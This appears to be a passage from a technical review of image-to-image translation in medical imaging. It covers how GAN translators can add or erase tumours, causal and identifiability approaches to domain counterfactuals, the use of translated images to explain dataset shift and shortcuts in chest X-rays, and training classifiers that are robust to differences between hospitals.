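The minimum of 400 erased tumours is reached only if no healthy patch gains one. A translator whose output matched the target distribution but did not depend on the input would erase about 450 and add about 50. Translation from the hospital with few tumours to the one with many must add at least 400 tumours per 1,000 patches for a perfect match.

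Optimal transport has to satisfy the same equation, so it would also erase at least 400. If the patches kept their original labels, at least 400 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would appear to be at most 60% accurate at the simulated hospital.

StarGAN's discriminator does not receive the target label, but its training still encourages these changes. A discriminator that can recognise the target hospital's stain can also learn that tumours are rare in real patches with that stain. The domain classification loss has a similar effect when stains are hard to tell apart. Suppose the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patches and differ only in their tumour rates. The best possible classifier then assigns the target hospital a probability of 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17 for a tumour patch and 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64 for a healthy patch. Erasing a tumour therefore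 lowers the generator's classification loss from 1.79 to 0.44.

Even in the five-hospital benchmark, where tumour rates are equal, the same problem could affect other features, such as tumour type or the amount of fat in the tissue.

### Adding and removing brain tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, varied the proportion of tumour images in the training data to test its effect on translating FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. They used a simulated dataset that contains both types of scan for each brain. Half of its 1,700 image slices showed tumours. They built their training sets from 1,400 slices and kept the other 300, 53% of which had tumours, for testing.

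The researchers compared three methods. They trained CycleGAN on unpaired scans, and a conditional GAN on paired scans with a discriminator that also received the original scan. They trained a third network on paired scans using only the L1 distance between its output and the correct scan. For each method, they trained 11 models, varying the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then ran a tumour classifier on each model's translations of the same 300 test slices. If translation preserved the diagnosis, the share classified as having tumours would be the same for all 11 models.

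For CycleGAN, this share rose with the proportion of tumours in the target training scans. The model trained with only healthy target scans removed tumours, and the one trained with only tumour scans added them to healthy brains. The conditional GAN's diagnoses were more stable, but its pixel error still varied with the training mix. The L1 network was the most consistent, although it failed to reproduce tumours when its training data contained none. It could translate healthy brains even after training only on tumour slices, probably because those slices also contain healthy tissue.

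The tumour classifier was only 80% accurate, but the true T1 scans provide additional evidence. In some examples, the classifier gave the right diagnosis for the outputs of all 33 models, yet the tumour was visibly smaller or larger than in the true scan, depending on the training mix.

The comparison between methods is less clear because CycleGAN's source scans were always half healthy, while the paired methods had the same proportion of tumours in both domains. The conditional GAN may have been more stable because of its paired training, its discriminator or these matching proportions. In slides about the work, Cohen and colleagues add that the dataset's tumours were inserted into healthy brains, whereas a real tumour affects the whole brain. They also tested only some of the loss terms then in use.

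Cohen and colleagues advised against showing such translations to doctors for diagnosis, but did not discourage using them as extra training data. That use is safer only if the labels remain correct.

Newer translators have similar problems outside medicine. According to *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), models that turn daytime street scenes into night scenes can invent traffic signals and headlights, because the discriminator treats frequent features of night photographs as part of their style. The proposed remedy also trains the discriminator to mark objects in the translated image, and penalises the generator for invented ones. This requires a list of object classes and annotated examples, so a similar method for tissue would require specifying in advance which structures a translator might invent.

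### Matching groups and single pairs

Supplying more information about which images correspond can also rule out wrong solutions. Shrestha and Fu do this by matching labelled subgroups separately, as in the cartoon-face example. They argue in their 2024 paper that two different distributions rarely share a rearrangement that leaves both unchanged. For example, reflecting every number about 0 preserves a Gaussian centred at 0 but moves one centred at 3 to −3, so a translator that has to match both groups can't use this reflection.

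Matching subgroups by diagnosis also means the translator doesn't have to erase tumours to reproduce the target hospital's tumour rate. It can still change features within each group, so it could turn one type of tumour into another.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) replaces these labels with one matched pair of images and a sparsity assumption, roughly that each feature of the original affects only a few features of the translation. Training therefore favours maps with few such dependencies.

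In the two-number example, this leaves only maps that keep darkness and nucleus size separate. They can swap the two numbers and reverse the direction of either or both, which gives eight possibilities. If the patch (1, 2) is known to become (6, 2) at the target hospital, only the plain shift fits. Without the sparsity assumption, this pair would not identify the map, because a reflection about the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) leaves that patch where it was and moves most others.

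Shrestha and colleagues tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data, where one matched pair reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. They then translated handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, where the correct output is the rotated original. With one matched pair, the error was 0.20. The subgroup method, which needed a label for every digit, had an error of 0.35, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.66 for StarGAN v2.

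Turning line drawings into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees was harder and required ten pairs. The method scored 0.32 on a measure of perceptual difference from the correct photographs, where lower is better, compared with 0.29 for the subgroup method, 0.39 for StarGAN v2 and 0.65 for CycleGAN. The researchers attribute the need for extra pairs to imperfect optimisation and to images meeting the sparsity assumption only approximately.

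A hospital could realistically collect ten matched patches for a change of scanner. For a change of stain, it might have only neighbouring slices of tissue, which are approximate pairs that the proof does not cover. StarGAN would also need a different architecture, because its instance normalisation makes each output position depend on the whole image. Shrestha and colleagues replaced this type of layer in their own network for that reason.

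### A causal model with few changes

Zhou and colleagues instead limit how many causes may differ between domains. Two of them, Kulinski and Inouye, earlier used ordinary translators to explain dataset shift. Zhou and colleagues cite that work as an approach that lacks theoretical grounding and may produce invalid counterfactuals.

Their model generates an image in two stages. A function f_d, specific to domain d, turns independent random numbers ε into latent variables, which are causes that nobody observes directly, such as the amount of dye in the tissue. A second function, g, turns the latent variables into an image and is the same in every domain. Both functions are invertible, so the counterfactual has a simple formula:

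x_{d→d′} = g(f_{d′}(f_d⁻¹(g⁻¹(x))))

The inverse g⁻¹ recovers the latent variables from the image, and f_d⁻¹ recovers the random numbers that generated them. The target domain's function f_{d′} then maps the same random numbers to new latent variables, which g turns into an image.

Recovering the true latent variables from images is very hard, but Zhou and colleagues proved that this formula does not require it. Suppose a second model describes the latent variables differently, for example by mixing dye concentration with tissue thickness. If h₁ translates the first description into the second and h₂ rearranges the random numbers, the second model's functions are:

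g′ = g ∘ h₁⁻¹ and f′_d = h₁ ∘ f_d ∘ h₂

The symbol ∘ means that the function on the right is applied first. When these functions go into the formula, each h meets its own inverse and cancels:

g ∘ h₁⁻¹ ∘ h₁ ∘ f_{d′} ∘ h₂ ∘ h₂⁻¹ ∘ f_d⁻¹ ∘ h₁⁻¹ ∘ h₁ ∘ g⁻¹ = g ∘ f_{d′} ∘ f_d⁻¹ ∘ g⁻¹

Both models therefore give the same counterfactual for every image. Conversely, any two models of this class that agree on all domain counterfactuals are related in this way and have the same number of latent variables whose mechanisms differ between domains.

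### The two sources of error

Fitting every domain's distribution perfectly is still not enough to identify the right model. Zhou and colleagues proved that the counterfactual error is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ distance to the nearest perfectly fitting model + largest distance from a perfectly fitting model to the truth

Both parts cover only models in which a limited number of mechanisms differ between domains. The first part shrinks as the estimated model fits the data better, but the second does not depend on the fit, so more images from the same domains can't remove it. The researchers derived an upper bound on the second part that grows with the number of mechanisms allowed to differ. They don't claim the bound is tight, but the bound suggests allowing as few differences as the data permit.

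This strategy relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the assumption that domains differ in only a few causal mechanisms. In the two-number example, suppose that the latent variables are darkness and nucleus size, and that only the mechanism for darkness differs. Allowing only one mechanism to change rules out a half turn, which would send (1, 2) to (4, −2) and requires both to change. It doesn't rule out a reversal of darkness alone, which also matches the target perfectly but sends (1, 2) to (4, 2) instead of (6, 2). Sparsity reduces the mean squared error from 8 to 4 here, but does not determine the counterfactual.

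Researchers usually don't know which mechanisms differ. With six latent variables, there are 15 possible pairs. Zhou and colleagues proved that any model in their class can be rewritten so that the differing mechanisms come last, without changing its counterfactuals or the distributions it produces. Training can therefore use one arrangement instead of trying all 15.

### Simulations and images

In the simulations, the researchers knew the correct counterfactual for every data point. For each setting, they generated ten random causal models with three domains and compared a sparse model with a dense one in which every mechanism could differ. When two of six mechanisms truly differed, the sparse model had a lower error regardless of which two they were. Its error approached the dense model's as the researchers allowed more mechanisms to differ.

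Allowing only one mechanism to differ gave the lowest average counterfactual error, even though the true number was two and the model could no longer fit the data properly. The researchers suggest using a sharp loss of fit to choose the number of mechanisms. Here, that rule would have selected two, which fitted better but gave slightly worse counterfactuals.

For images, they used networks that are only approximately invertible. They checked the results with one classifier that tested whether the domain had changed and another that tested whether a separate class had stayed the same, as it should. For coloured handwritten digits, the domain was the rotation and the class was the digit. In 3D-Shapes, the domain was the shape of an object. In Causal3DIdent, another set of computer-generated scenes, it was the background colour. The figures below are percentages.

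| Dataset | Model | Domain changed | Class kept | Class kept after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Dense | 92.72 | 59.60 | 62.29 |
| Coloured digits | Sparse | 94.48 | 72.95 | 85.74 |
| 3D-Shapes | Dense | 80.92 | 32.64 | 32.60 |
| 3D-Shapes | Sparse | 96.72 | 64.99 | 79.84 |
| Causal3DIdent | Dense | 92.17 | 48.83 | 49.17 |
| Causal3DIdent | Sparse | 84.15 | 79.73 | 79.73 |

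The sparse model kept the class much more often on all three datasets. Sharing the function g alone was not enough, because a version with entirely separate networks for each domain kept the class about as often as the dense model. On Causal3DIdent, sparsity also lowered the model's success at changing the domain by 8 points.

The last two columns again show why a successful round trip is weak evidence of a correct translation. On 3D-Shapes, the classifier assigned the right class to 64.99% of the sparse model's images in the target domain, and to 79.84% after they were translated back to their original domain. By this measure, at least 14.85% of the images lost their class in translation and regained it on the way back. The class scores also cover only one property of each image, so a translation with the right digit could still have the wrong handwriting.

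### What the assumptions exclude

Zhou and colleagues introduce their question with the example of a scan from one hospital and its counterpart at another, but their image experiments use digits, clothing and computer-generated scenes. Several of their assumptions would be hard to satisfy with hospital data.

Invertibility means that an image contains everything needed to reconstruct its causes, and that each image has exactly one counterpart. A low-resolution scanner violates the first condition because it discards detail. Staining violates the second if a laboratory's colours vary slightly from day to day and the image doesn't record what caused the variation.

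The model also excludes attributes that vary in one domain but are fixed in another. In CelebA-D, for example, a blond woman and a brown-haired woman should both become black-haired men, so the original hair colour can't be recovered. Zhou and colleagues therefore let a domain change how a latent variable varies, but not make it constant. Shrestha and Fu's proofs likewise assume a one-to-one correspondence between the domains.

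The sparsity assumption is most plausible when only one thing changes, such as the scanner. Two hospitals with different patients, dyes and scanners may differ in many mechanisms, and the theory then allows a large error.

Even a correct model might not answer a doctor's question. The formula replaces every mechanism that differs between the domains, including the mechanisms of disease. Suppose a latent variable for tumour growth makes a tumour visible in the top half of patients at the source hospital but only in the top tenth at the target. If the model keeps each patient's rank, the 400 patients in every 1,000 who fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles lose their tumours. This correctly describes what they would have been like as members of the target hospital's population, but not how the same tissue would look on the target hospital's scanner. To predict how the tissue would look,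 a user would have to keep the disease mechanism fixed while changing the others. That requires knowing which latent variables represent disease, and the method does not recover them.

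## Showing how data sources differ with translated images

Kulinski and Inouye define an explanation of a dataset shift as a map, T, that turns data from one source into data resembling another's. Comparing averages is the simplest version, because it amounts to moving every example by the same amount:

T(x) = x + (μ₂ − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two sources. For tables of numbers, Kulinski and Inouye propose more detailed maps that a person can still read. A k-sparse map changes at most k columns. A k-cluster map sorts the examples into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount. Neither suits raw images, where a change in one pixel means little. Kulinski and Inouye instead train an image translator and show the operator originals beside their translations.

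### Slides from five hospitals

Kulinski and Inouye's main image experiment uses Camelyon17, a tumour benchmark with data from five hospitals. It contains 455,954 patches from 50 slides, according to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). They trained one StarGAN with each hospital as a domain, following the original 2017 procedure except that they did not crop the images to their centres. They then translated patches between every pair of hospitals and arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each source hospital and a column for each target.

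They compared this grid with two other ways of looking for differences. Unpaired samples of real patches from each hospital hinted at a difference in staining, but the colours were hard to compare because every patch contained different tissue. They also tried Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that most influence a classifier's decision. They applied it to a network trained to recognise hospitals and learned nothing useful, which is unsurprising because a heat map shows where a difference lies and a stain covers the whole patch. They did not try plotting each hospital's average colour, which would have been a much easier way to find a difference in staining.

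Kulinski and Inouye concluded from the translated pairs that each hospital has a characteristic level of staining. Hospital 1 stains lightly, for example, so translating a patch to it usually makes the patch paler. In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, they reported that translations to hospital 3 were a deeper purple, apparently because that hospital uses more haematoxylin. They also saw that patches with tumour cells or lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, still had them after translation.

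They judged all of this by eye. They report no measurement of how closely the colours matched the target hospital's, and they did not run a tumour classifier on the translations, so the pairs don't show how much staining contributes to a classifier's errors. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, a classifier trained on three of the hospitals was 78.7% accurate at one of the other two and 67.3% at the other, a gap that an operator could not have predicted from the grid.

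Camelyon17 also has no real counterpart to check a translated patch against. Counterparts do exist for some other shifts. *Potential of Image2Image translation in reducing AI bias* reconstructed the same CT scans with two methods and trained CycleGAN to translate between them, so each translated scan can be checked against the real reconstruction.

### Whether the advice was sound

Kulinski and Inouye advise anyone building a model for a new hospital to control for staining, for instance by randomly altering the colours of training images (colour augmentation). They did not test this, but Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) did in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, where randomly varying the colours of the two dyes gave 90.5% accuracy at an unseen hospital, up from a previous best of 75.3%.

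The strength of the augmentation may matter too. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026), mild colour augmentation gave an average accuracy of 80.4% and strong augmentation 88.4%, although both varied by about 7 points between training runs. A method that searches for the stain changes most likely to mislead the classifier reached 93.9% and varied by 1.6 points. The translated pairs don't show how strong the augmentation should be.

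The advice was good but not new. Gao and colleagues credit their colour augmentation to a 2018 paper, and *WILDS* had already suggested that models could learn to handle variation in staining. The StarGAN experiment is better seen as a successful test on a difference researchers already knew about.

Some of what looks like staining may also come from the scanners. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) report in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* that one scanner digitised the slides from three of the hospitals, while the other two hospitals each used a different model. The scanner model could therefore explain a colour difference between two hospitals only if at least one of them is outside that group of three. Kulinski and Inouye number the hospitals instead of naming them, so a reader can't tell which of their pairs involve a change of scanner.

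The hospitals' slides also differ in their tumours. In the full collection, which is larger than the benchmark, each hospital supplied 100 training slides. At LabPON, a laboratory in the east of the Netherlands, 25 slides contained a metastasis larger than 2 millimetres, and 4 contained only a smaller one, between 0.2 and 2 millimetres. At Rijnstate Hospital, the figures were 11 and 22. The organisers deliberately selected slides by type of metastasis, so these numbers don't describe the hospitals' ordinary patients, but a translator still learns from the selected slides.

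Gao and colleagues also note that the benchmark's hospitals differ in cancer stage. Stage is related to the size and number of metastases and correlates with other visible features of the tumour. Kulinski and Inouye report no such change in their translations.

### Hats and bald heads

Data sources may still differ when translated images show no change, as an experiment on faces shows. Kulinski and Inouye trained StarGAN on five groups of CelebA photographs: people with blond hair, brown hair, a fringe, a hat or a bald head. It turned blond hair brown, but it could not add hats, and it left the hair in place when translating people to the bald group. The paper's discussion section attributes these failures to StyleGAN, a different network, but the appendix that describes the experiment names StarGAN.

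Kulinski and Inouye suggest that StarGAN is biased towards changing an image's style while keeping its content. The cycle-consistency loss may cause this bias, and may also explain why StarGAN could not fully remove the sunglasses and brain lesions. When the generator translates an image back, it must reproduce the original hairstyle, which is easier if the hair stays visible in the translated image. Kulinski and Inouye did not test what causes the bias.

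If many translations show the same change, the operator can investigate it as a possible difference between the sources. Even if no translation shows a change, the sources may differ in a way that StarGAN can't reproduce.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that two hospitals differ in tissue structure. The translator reveals a real structural difference 10% of the time and never invents one. After seeing no structural change, the operator should lower the probability of a difference only slightly:

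0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

If a translator showed 90% of real colour differences between data sources and no false ones, seeing no colour change in the translated images would lower the probability of a real difference from 50% to 9%. But real translators also add false features, so a visible change needs confirmation too.

Kulinski and Inouye call the missing changes "unknown unknowns" because the operator can't tell from the pairs that anything is missing. They call for methods to measure such gaps but don't offer one for images.

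Other translators can reveal changes of shape, at least in simple images. Kulinski and Inouye made a dataset of images that each contained three handwritten digits, with the middle digit even in the source and odd in the target. They used DIVA, a network that stores domain information separately from the rest of the image, and swapped it between a source image and a target image. The middle digit changed between even and odd, and the other two stayed the same.

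The researchers already knew how the data sources differed, which makes any explanation easier to understand. In another experiment, they changed the colours of digits and backgrounds and explained the shift with a three-cluster map. They suspected that they could interpret the result only because they already knew what had changed. An operator investigating a new hospital would not have that knowledge.

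### A score for the whole group

For data in tables and text, Kulinski and Inouye measure how much of a shift a map accounts for with a score called PercentExplained:

PE = 1 − W²(T(source), target) / W²(source, target)

W² is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest mean squared distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A map that changes nothing scores 0%, and one whose outputs match the target distribution exactly scores 100%.

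The score helps an operator decide how detailed a map needs to be. Kulinski and Inouye used it on tumour measurements, with benign tumours as the source and malignant ones as the target. Shifting the averages of four of the nine measurements explained 50% of the difference, and shifting all nine explained nearly 80%. They also used it on census records, online comments and artificial clouds of points. They did not calculate it for StarGAN's translations of slides or faces.

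Even a perfect score there would not have shown that the translations were correct. In the earlier example with two numbers per patch, the two clouds are five units apart, so W²(source, target) is 25. Every rotation followed by the shift leaves a remaining distance of zero, so it scores 1 − 0/25, or 100%. The table assumes that the correct map is a shift of five units, and compares these maps with one that keeps the patches in their proper places relative to each other but moves them only four units.

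| Map | (1, 0) goes to | PercentExplained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5 (correct) | (6, 0) | 100% | 0 |
| Shift by 4 | (5, 0) | 96% | 1 |
| Quarter turn, then shift by 5 | (5, 1) | 100% | 4 |
| Half turn, then shift by 5 | (4, 0) | 100% | 8 |

The half turn has eight times the error of the incomplete shift but a better PercentExplained score. That metric compares groups, so it can't detect that the wrong individuals ended up in each place.

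In *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in practice. They used a k-cluster map to turn low-income people into high-income people in part of the same census data. The map reduced the distance between the two groups by 87%, partly by turning a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. It changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people. Such a map would be useless to a policymaker who wants to know how people could earn more.

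Their remedy is to calculate PercentExplained separately for each subgroup, such as men and women, and train the map to raise the lowest of these scores:

worst-group PE = min(PE₁, PE₂, …)

In the census example, this raised the score for women from 73.6% to 81.8%, while the overall score fell only from 87% to 86.6%. For slides, the subgroups could be tumour and normal patches. A translator that erased tumours would then score badly, because its translated tumour patches would not resemble the target hospital's. But a rotation within each subgroup could still score 100%.

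Stein and colleagues also applied the idea to photographs of mammals. A program captioned each photograph, the map added or removed words, and an image generator made a new image from the revised caption. The ordinary k-cluster map turned antelopes into porcupines by removing "horns" and adding "spiky". The map trained on subgroups turned them into horses, which are also hoofed animals. It raised the worst-group score from −16.6% to −4.7%, but a negative score means that it still moved at least one subgroup further from its target.

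### Correlation and cause

Kulinski and Inouye warn that people may wrongly read their explanations as causal. The maps probably show only correlations, which hidden factors may explain. They recommend treating an explanation as one step in a diagnosis and investigating further before acting on it, especially when the stakes are high.

Their own census example is easy to misread in this way. They mapped men to women and reported the largest income gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree. In that cluster, nearly 100% of men and 38% of women earned more than $50,000 a year. But they formed the clusters using income as well as age and education. So the male cluster seems to consist of men selected for their high incomes, and is a poor guide to what men of that age and education usually earn.

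A deeper purple in one hospital's slides could come from the dye, thicker tissue slices, the scanner or tissue with more nuclei. The translated images would look much the same whatever the cause, but each would need a different remedy.

### X-rays that reveal their source

Image translation has also exposed differences between data sources that researchers then checked by experiment. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They followed the common practice of taking training images with and without the disease from different sources. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from scientific publications and websites. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the source instead of the disease. On X-rays from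 other sources, the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance.

The researchers trained CycleGAN to translate between the two collections to find out how they differed. It made the lungs more opaque when adding COVID-19 and clearer when removing it, as a radiologist would expect. It also changed features that are not signs of disease. It frequently added or removed written annotations and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and it changed the brightness of the image borders.

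They then swapped the side markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. This multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds by as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. This is direct evidence that the classifier used the markers, but it comes from a single pair of images.

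DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the X-rays in each collection. The averages showed consistent differences in the markers and borders, which confirms that these differences were not artifacts of CycleGAN. Averaging reveals a difference without a translator when the difference always appears in the same part of the image.

The study's broader claims about CycleGAN are weaker. The researchers expected it to capture more features than heat maps do because its training rewards finding every difference between the collections. But StarGAN, whose training has a similar aim, failed to produce hats. The researchers also concluded that CycleGAN had altered most of the features their classifiers used, because the classifiers reliably assigned translated X-rays to the opposite class. But changing a few influential features could be enough to reverse a prediction, as the effect of the side markers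 suggests.

Heat maps were useful in this study because some of the differences had a fixed location. The maps highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the COVID-positive images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, more than almost all of the 1,000 random patches did.

### Checking against a known difference

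Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, compared racial groups within one collection rather than sources. They trained a GAN on 164,548 chest X-rays without labels. They found the lists of input numbers from which the GAN could approximately reproduce real X-rays, and looked for the direction that best separated one group's lists from another's. Moving along that direction gradually changed an X-ray from one group's typical appearance to the other's. Between white and black patients, the lungs became more opaque and the shoulder bones and right lung changed shape.

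When the method was tested on cardiomegaly, a condition in which the heart is enlarged, the heart grew in the generated images, as it should. The method can therefore reveal at least one real change of shape, which StarGAN could not do with hats or bald heads. This test doesn't confirm the results for race, where the correct answer is unknown. The racial groups may also differ in age or illness, and a direction that separates them would include any visible effects of those differences.

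A method designed around known differences can also provide evidence that a difference is absent. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from one source into two equal groups, altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, and trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. Because the alteration was the only systematic difference, each classifier became a detector for the altered property.

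The researchers then ran the detectors on four COVID-19 datasets. If a detector could distinguish positive from negative cases, the dataset contained that shortcut. The detectors found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three also contain patients with COVID-19, so the disease alone does not seem to trigger the detectors. A negative result from a detector is informative, unlike an unchanged translation, because the detector was trained to recognise the difference. But it covers only the property the researchers chose in advance, whereas a translator can reveal a difference nobody thought to look for.

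## Training classifiers on translated images

Developers can also use translated images to make a classifier less sensitive to where its images come from. In an image classifier, a large network, g, turns the image x into a representation z = g(x), which is a list of numbers, and a small network turns z into a prediction. If a tissue patch and its translation to another hospital have the same representation, they get the same prediction, so a change of hospital should affect the classifier less.

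Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN for this purpose in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* and called the method DIRT-GAN. It addresses domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on images from several domains and then applied to a domain that was not in the training data.

### Two circles

Many earlier methods only made the overall distribution of representations match across domains. Nguyen and colleagues use two domains of points to show how this can fail. The points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 in one domain and radius 3 in the other. Dividing each point by its distance from the centre moves both domains onto a circle of radius 1, where their distributions match perfectly. But points at the same angle have different class labels in the two domains, so a classifier trained on the first domain would get every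 point in the second wrong.

A good representation therefore has to meet two conditions, where y is the class label and d is the domain:

p(z | d) is the same for every d

p(y | z, d) is the same for every d

The circles meet only the first condition.

### What the theorem requires

Suppose that f is a smooth, invertible map that turns each class of images in domain d into the same class in domain d′, matching that class's distribution exactly. Nguyen and colleagues proved that both conditions then hold for the two domains if translation leaves the representation unchanged:

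g(x) = g(f(x)) for every image x

For tissue slides, f translates one hospital's tumour patches into the other's, and g gives each patch the same representation before and after translation. The representations of tumour patches therefore have the same distribution at both hospitals. The same argument applies to healthy patches. If tumours are equally common at both hospitals, combining the two classes gives the first condition, and Bayes' rule gives the second.

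The theorem does not require f to produce the correct domain counterfactual. If J(x) is the factor by which f stretches the space of images around x, the assumption about f is:

p(x | y, d) = J(x) · p(f(x) | y, d′)

J(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities. If the class proportions are the same in both domains, this gives p(y | x, d) = p(y | f(x), d′). A patch and its translation must therefore be equally likely to show a tumour, but they need not show the same tissue.

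A representation can meet both conditions only if every domain has the same class proportions, because multiplying p(z | d) by p(y | z, d) and summing over z gives p(y | d). Nguyen and colleagues consider this reasonable because many classification datasets are balanced, including the five-hospital tumour benchmark. Real hospitals, however, differ in the proportion of their patients who are ill.

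In the earlier example, tumours appear in half of the first hospital's patches and a tenth of the second's. If a patch's representation is three times as common among tumour patches as among healthy ones, the patch has a 75% chance of containing a tumour at the first hospital but only 25% at the second. Matching the overall distribution of representations between the hospitals would not solve this, and it would force some tumour patches to share representations with healthy ones.

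### From theorem to training

Nguyen and colleagues used StarGAN's generator, G, as the map between domains. They gave it the label of the image's own domain as well as the target label. This removes the need to infer the source from the pixels, and it costs nothing here because the training images already have domain labels. They trained StarGAN first and then trained the classifier to minimise:

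E[prediction loss(y, g(x)) + ‖g(x) − g(G(x, d, d′))‖²]

The first term rewards correct predictions on real images. The second penalises any difference between the representations of an image and its translation. A network that gave every image the same representation would reduce the second term to zero but could not predict the labels. The classifier needs StarGAN only during training.

StarGAN's losses do not guarantee the kind of map the theorem assumes, because they match whole domains rather than individual classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filling each training batch with images of a single class, so that the discriminator compares real and translated images of the same class. They found they could relax this requirement because the generator "almost always" kept an image's class, but they do not report how often it did.

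They could easily have run a stricter check on Rotated MNIST, one of their datasets. It contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits at six angles, so every translation has a correct answer to compare it with. The check would have been worthwhile, since StarGAN v2 did badly when Shrestha and colleagues later tested it on rotating digits by 90 degrees.

### Small gains over other methods

Nguyen and colleagues left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the missing one. The table gives averages over all choices of missing domain.

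| Dataset | Domains | DIRT-GAN | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles, from 0 to 75 degrees | 98.6% | 97.2% (DIVA) |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 76.4% | 74.38% (DGER) |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 83.62% | 81.70% (MetaReg) |

On the digits, nearly all of the improvement came from the two extreme angles, which lie outside the range of the training angles. DIRT-GAN scored 97.2% and 97.1% there, compared with 93.5% and 93.0% for DIVA. At the other four angles, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. On PACS, DIRT-GAN had the best score on only one of the four domains, sketches.

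The tables don't include a basic control in which the same network is trained in the ordinary way on the pooled images, without translations. DIRT-GAN's training on PACS also included random colour changes and converted 10% of the images to greyscale. These changes might have helped with sketches even without StarGAN.

Such a control matters because ordinary training is hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), published before DIRT-GAN, tested nine algorithms under identical conditions, and ordinary training did as well as the eight specialised methods. Ordinary training scored 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, 77.4% on VLCS and 85.7% on PACS. The VLCS and PACS scores are higher than DIRT-GAN's, but the studies used different networks, so the comparison isn't fair. A margin of two points could easily come from the choice of network or tuning.

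A few months after DIRT-GAN, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, for which they trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. They did not test DIRT-GAN, but the method labelled CycleGAN in their results is actually a StarGAN. For this method, they translated each training image into a random domain, kept its label and trained the classifier only on the translations.

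This method was consistently the best when the label and the domain were strongly correlated in training but not in testing. It helped less when the test domain was rare or missing in training, the situation DIRT-GAN was designed for. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs was among the best methods in that situation, though not on the tissue slides. Algorithms that enforce invariance rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

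The correlated setting is hard for a translator. For the tissue slides, Wiles and colleagues arranged the data so that almost all or almost none of a hospital's patches had tumours. Training on such data strongly favours adding or removing tumours whenever StarGAN changes the hospital, which would make the retained labels wrong. They don't report whether this happened. Their averages also include several datasets in which the domain was an object's colour, which StarGAN changes easily.

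### Pairing scans with their translations

Medical researchers have developed the same idea using other translators. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chest X-rays and mammograms. Contrastive learning trains a network, without diagnostic labels, to give two versions of one image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. The two versions normally differ by random crops and brightness changes. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each real image with a version translated to look as if it came from a randomly chosen scanner, then applied the usual random changes to both.

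If z and z′ are the representations of such a pair, the loss in one version of the method is:

L = −log [exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, z_k)/τ)]

Here s measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum covers all the other images in the batch, including the partner. Giving every image the same representation would minimise DIRT-GAN's squared distance but not this loss, because the sum would be large too.

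The translator is a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a set of latent variables, u, and then reconstructs it. To change the scanner from s₁ to s₂, it computes:

ε = (x − μ(u, s₁)) / σ(u, s₁)

x̃ = μ(u, s₂) + σ(u, s₂) · ε

The decoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel, and ε holds the detail that the mean leaves out. If s₂ equals s₁, the second line gives back x exactly, so same-domain translation is correct by construction.

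The mammograms came from five scanners, one of which produced about 90% of the images. After pretraining, Roschewitz and colleagues trained classifiers on varying numbers of labelled real images. The gains were largest on rare scanners and with few labels. With the pretrained network frozen and 2,230 labelled mammograms, the AUC for breast density rose by 3 points on one rare scanner and by 0.7 and 1.3 points on two others. On mammograms from Vietnam, which were not used in pretraining, it rose by 4 to 6 points with about 560 to 1,120 labels. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the gains were mostly between 0.6 and 2.5 points. With many labels, the differences largely disappeared.

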